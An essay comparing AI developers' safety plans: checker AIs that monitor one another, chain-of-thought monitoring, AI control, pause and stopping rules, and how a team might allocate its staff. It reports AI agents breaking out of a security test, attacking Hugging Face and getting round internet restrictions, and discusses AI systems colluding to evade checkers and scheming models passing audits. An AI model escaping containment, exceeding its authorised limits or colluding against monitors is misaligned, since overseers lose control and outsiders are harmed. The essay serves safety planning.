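| Karnofsky | Within a year | 6 months to 2 years before a rival is likely to deploy similar AI | Special precautions for as long as the lead lasts |
| Bowman | Probably before 2030 | No fixed delay, but a pause if safeguards are inadequate | Little enough to allow wide commercial release |
| Hobbhahn | 2027 | A delay of at most 3 months | Up to 2 times the running cost for ordinary work and 5 times for high-stakes work |

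Hobbhahn would pay twice as much for models whose reasoning people can read, and five times as much when the work is high-stakes. If a tenth of a company's computing went to high-stakes work, its total bill would be 2.3 times as large (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5). He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay that either.

The company Karnofsky describes can take more precautions because it can give up some of its lead over other companies. It faces what he calls action risk, that its own AI turns against people, and inaction risk, that it holds back and a less careful company causes a disaster. By 2025 he had joined Anthropic and was recommending cheap, practical measures that other companies might copy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). Such measures are useful even to a company with no lead.

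### Which measures come first

Karnofsky would have Magma use many different AI systems to check one another. Some would search for the best argument that another system is deceiving people, and others would simply judge whether it is. Magma would penalise some checkers heavily for false alarms and others for missing a fault that was found another way. It would let only some checkers see another system's internals, and withhold random facts from others.

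This variety makes it harder for the systems to conspire. A checker clever enough to notice a plot against people might also notice that the plotters could reward it later for keeping quiet. A simpler checker might not notice the possible reward, but it might not notice the plot either. Karnofsky considers it an open question whether such collusion would defeat the scheme. Collusion might also appear only once the systems had become very capable, so early success wouldn't show that the scheme would keep working.

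One of Bowman's top priorities was keeping up with the best AI, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. He also wanted training methods good enough to get useful research out of the first human-level AI, and safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it. He thought these safeguards might matter as much as the training, largely because deliberately misaligned test models make progress on them easier to measure. Bowman hoped that a company near the front could show the others that safety was practical, but keeping up also gives rivals a reason to hurry.

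Hobbhahn set two minimum requirements: nobody can steal the model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research isn't scheming successfully. To meet the second, he would keep the chain of thought readable and monitor it closely. If it became unreadable or stopped reflecting the model's real reasons, he would rely mainly on control, an approach he takes from the research group Redwood Research. Control means assuming that the model is scheming and looking for ways to get useful work out of it while limiting the harm it can do.

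That switch is the most useful part of his plan in late 2026, because Astra's chain of thought has become harder to monitor. A developer following the plan would now be moving staff from reading models' reasoning to restricting and checking what the models do.

### What critics found missing

Bowman and Hobbhahn wanted security that could stop all but the most determined attacks by the most capable states by the time AI reached roughly human level. A critic who commented on *The Checklist* wanted protection against even those attacks as soon as AI made the people who improve it more than five times as productive. Theft matters so much mainly because, as Hobbhahn points out, nobody can make a thief use the owner's safeguards.

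Kokotajlo's figures imply that AI would make programmers five times as fast only ten months after his forecast. Hobbhahn doubted that a company could carry out every recommendation for the highest level of security in two or three years. Security work therefore has to start before work on equally important measures that take only weeks to install.

The plans also give little detail about the final stage. Bowman listed no tasks for his last stage, life with broadly superhuman AI, because he hoped his company would have no major decisions left to make. But before that stage, somebody must solve alignment completely, or solve a problem almost as hard. The critic thought there were few plausible ways to do this and that each would probably fail.

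The critic would rather stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, make it trustworthy enough to decide questions that people can't check, and wait perhaps five years or more before building anything far more capable. Alignment researchers would need to achieve less under this plan, but it would require much more from competitors, who would also have to wait.

Commenters on Hobbhahn's plan objected that he had left out work with governments, such as demonstrations for officials, emergency planning and preparation for a treaty. One commenter wanted companies to decide in advance what the others should do if one company pulled far ahead, such as merging with it or appealing to governments together. Others thought Hobbhahn had said too little about how to align the first AI to work as a researcher, or what to do once somebody else had copied it.

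Hobbhahn himself listed further conditions, including trustworthy company leaders, no war, good enough international governance and no sabotage of training by outsiders. If each of these four independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 41 percent. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends covering many scenarios and favouring plans that depend on the fewest conditions.

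*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, expects many of his strategies to fail. It suggests that leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, no matter who built it. This would remove much of the reason to hurry. But the companies would need a way to compare their models' alignment, and a model that hides its aims could win the comparison.

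### Plans for different degrees of political will

Government decisions could matter more than anything a developer does alone. In 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published plans for different degrees of political will. He then helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that describes several ways the United States could respond to the approach of superintelligence in 2029. Hamamoto (2026) reports the team's estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*.

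| Plan | What happens | Time from an automated coder to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown and verify it | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
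| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Eli Lifland estimated the times and the chances of avoiding a takeover, and the last column gives the range among five members of the team. Lifland has little confidence in his exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. He didn't score Plan S, an indefinite halt.

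Under Plan A, the two governments count the chips that AI needs, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training while they install equipment to detect such training. Training then resumes in public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop making it more capable and work on alignment for five years. Plan A therefore includes the long wait that Bowman's critic wanted. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued for roughly a decade of slower, open development instead of a race.

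One critic of the plan feared that researchers would find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which counting chips wouldn't prevent, and wanted to restrict the publication of AI research. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the team replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but conceded that Plan S might be even better than Plan A.

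A funder can use Lifland's figures to help choose between politics and engineering. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would make a takeover 0.47 points less likely, compared with 0.15 points for a move from D to C. So campaigning for an international deal is the better choice if it can raise the probability of Plan A at least a third as much as the same effort could raise that of Plan C. The time available matters more to a technical team. Under Plan C or D, the team would have about a year after the automated coder arrived, so most of its measures would have to exist already.

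### Dividing a team's time

Suppose a team of 20 researchers has money for two years. They think AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in that time, with the two years equally likely. If it doesn't, they think it is equally likely to arrive in years 3 to 10 or later. They have three possible projects:

- a monitor for present models, which they can use at once
- a training method that will be ready in a year
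- a theory of stable goals that needs ten years

The table gives the value of a fixed percentage increase in the work on each project, depending on when AGI arrives. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Project | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3–10 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Training method | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The values for the first two years are high because few other safeguards would exist by then. The monitor soon loses its value because later models will need a different one. Multiplying each value by the probability of its period gives

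- monitor: 0.25 × 10 + 0.375 × 1 = 2.875
- training method: 0.125 × 10 + 0.375 × 3 + 0.375 × 1 = 2.75
- theory: 0.375 × 5 = 1.875

With logarithmic returns, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, one more person on a project is worth the project's total divided by the number of people already on it. The team does best when this value is the same for all three projects, so it should divide its people in proportion to the totals. If the chance of early arrival falls to 5 percent, the totals become 0.975, 2.15 and 2.375.

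| Project | People at a 25% chance | People at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 8 | 3 |
| Training method | 7 | 8 |
| Theory | 5 | 9 |

The training method gets nearly the same number of people in both cases, so the team can start on it before agreeing on when general AI will arrive. The disagreement mostly affects staffing for the other two projects, which should get equal numbers of people if the chance of early arrival is one in six.

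Other people's work can matter as much as the date. If ten people elsewhere already work on the theory, the team should put nobody on it when the chance of early arrival is 25 percent, and only three people when it is 5 percent. The value of the theory also depends on somebody continuing it for eight years after the team's money runs out. If there is only an even chance of that, and nobody else is working on the theory yet, the team should put three people on it instead of five when the chance of early arrival is 25 percent.

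The formula doesn't account for the minimum size of a project. If three people can't keep a monitor working, the team should borrow another group's monitor or do without one. The team should also repeat the calculation after a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it has about a 14 percent chance (12.5/87.5) of arriving in the second year, and the training method should be ready to use.

### Keeping the work ready

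A finished measure can stop working when the next model appears, so its owners should test it on every new model they can access. Bowman expected that once AI was speeding up AI research, a company would have to assess every significant advance, not just each new model. Testing would then have to be fast and largely automatic. A measure isn't ready if only one person understands it, so the owners should also record who knows how to install it and how long installation took.

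The most useful entry in such a record is the highest level of ability at which the measure has worked. The ability recorded should be the one most likely to defeat the measure, not general intelligence. For a monitor that reads the chain of thought, that ability is how well the model can control what it writes there. Astra scored nearly four times as high on this as Sol, so the monitor's success with Sol was little reason to trust it with Astra.

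The tests have to be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose a team will trust its monitor only if it catches at least 90 percent of planted faults, and the monitor's true rate has dropped to 80 percent. The monitor will still pass about one time in five with 20 planted faults, but less than one time in a hundred with 100.

In a 2025 plan, Anthropic described auditing a model at several points during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developers look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If the same failures keep happening, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

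But every new attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass. If a training method never produces an aligned model, and each audit has an independent one-in-five chance of missing the fault, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten models will pass. With three attempts, the chance is 49 percent. Developers should therefore limit the number of attempts before they begin.

### Stopping rules and the events of 2026

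A limit on attempts is one kind of stopping rule, in which a developer decides in advance what result will make it stop. Hobbhahn thought that if a company could improve only one part of its safety culture, its leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then actively look for it. Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare its finances, staff and technical systems for a pause, because an unprepared company might not survive one.

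In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bowman's critic had predicted in 2024 that Anthropic would probably be unable to keep risk within a reasonable limit at the critical stage, and that much would then depend on how clearly it explained any loosening of its rules.

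Karnofsky's inaction risk is a serious argument for this exception, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one get ahead. But if three companies are equally advanced and each will pause only if it has a clear lead, none of them will pause, even if all three have seen the same alarming result. A better exception would state what the other companies have to do. For instance, a company could promise to pause if its two closest rivals agree to do so within a month.

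OpenAI did stop some of its work. In July, its agents had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one part of its training for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests.

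The shelved release is the best example of a test working, since it kept a faulty model from the public. The two pauses came only after agents had gone beyond their limits. They still show that a leading company will sometimes stop because of a specific failure, without waiting for proof that its whole approach is unsafe. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, so the pauses in training didn't extend to deployment. Outsiders also hear mainly about the pauses that companies announce, and can't tell how many bad results led to no pause.

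A two-week pause is long enough to close a hole in a network filter or install a monitor that already works, but far too short to invent a new way of aligning a model. If pauses stay this short, only partial solutions finished and tested beforehand will help.

A developer also needs a rule for starting again. A numerical threshold is harder to bend than a rule based on the company's confidence, which outsiders can't check and which may grow as a competitor's release date approaches. In the example, the company could decide that if the monitor catches fewer than 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, the model loses access to the company's code that day. A named person outside the product team would have the power to cut off access. The model would regain access only after the monitor passed tests on two new sets of planted sabotage, at least one of them written by outsiders. After three failed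 attempts, the company would discard the model.
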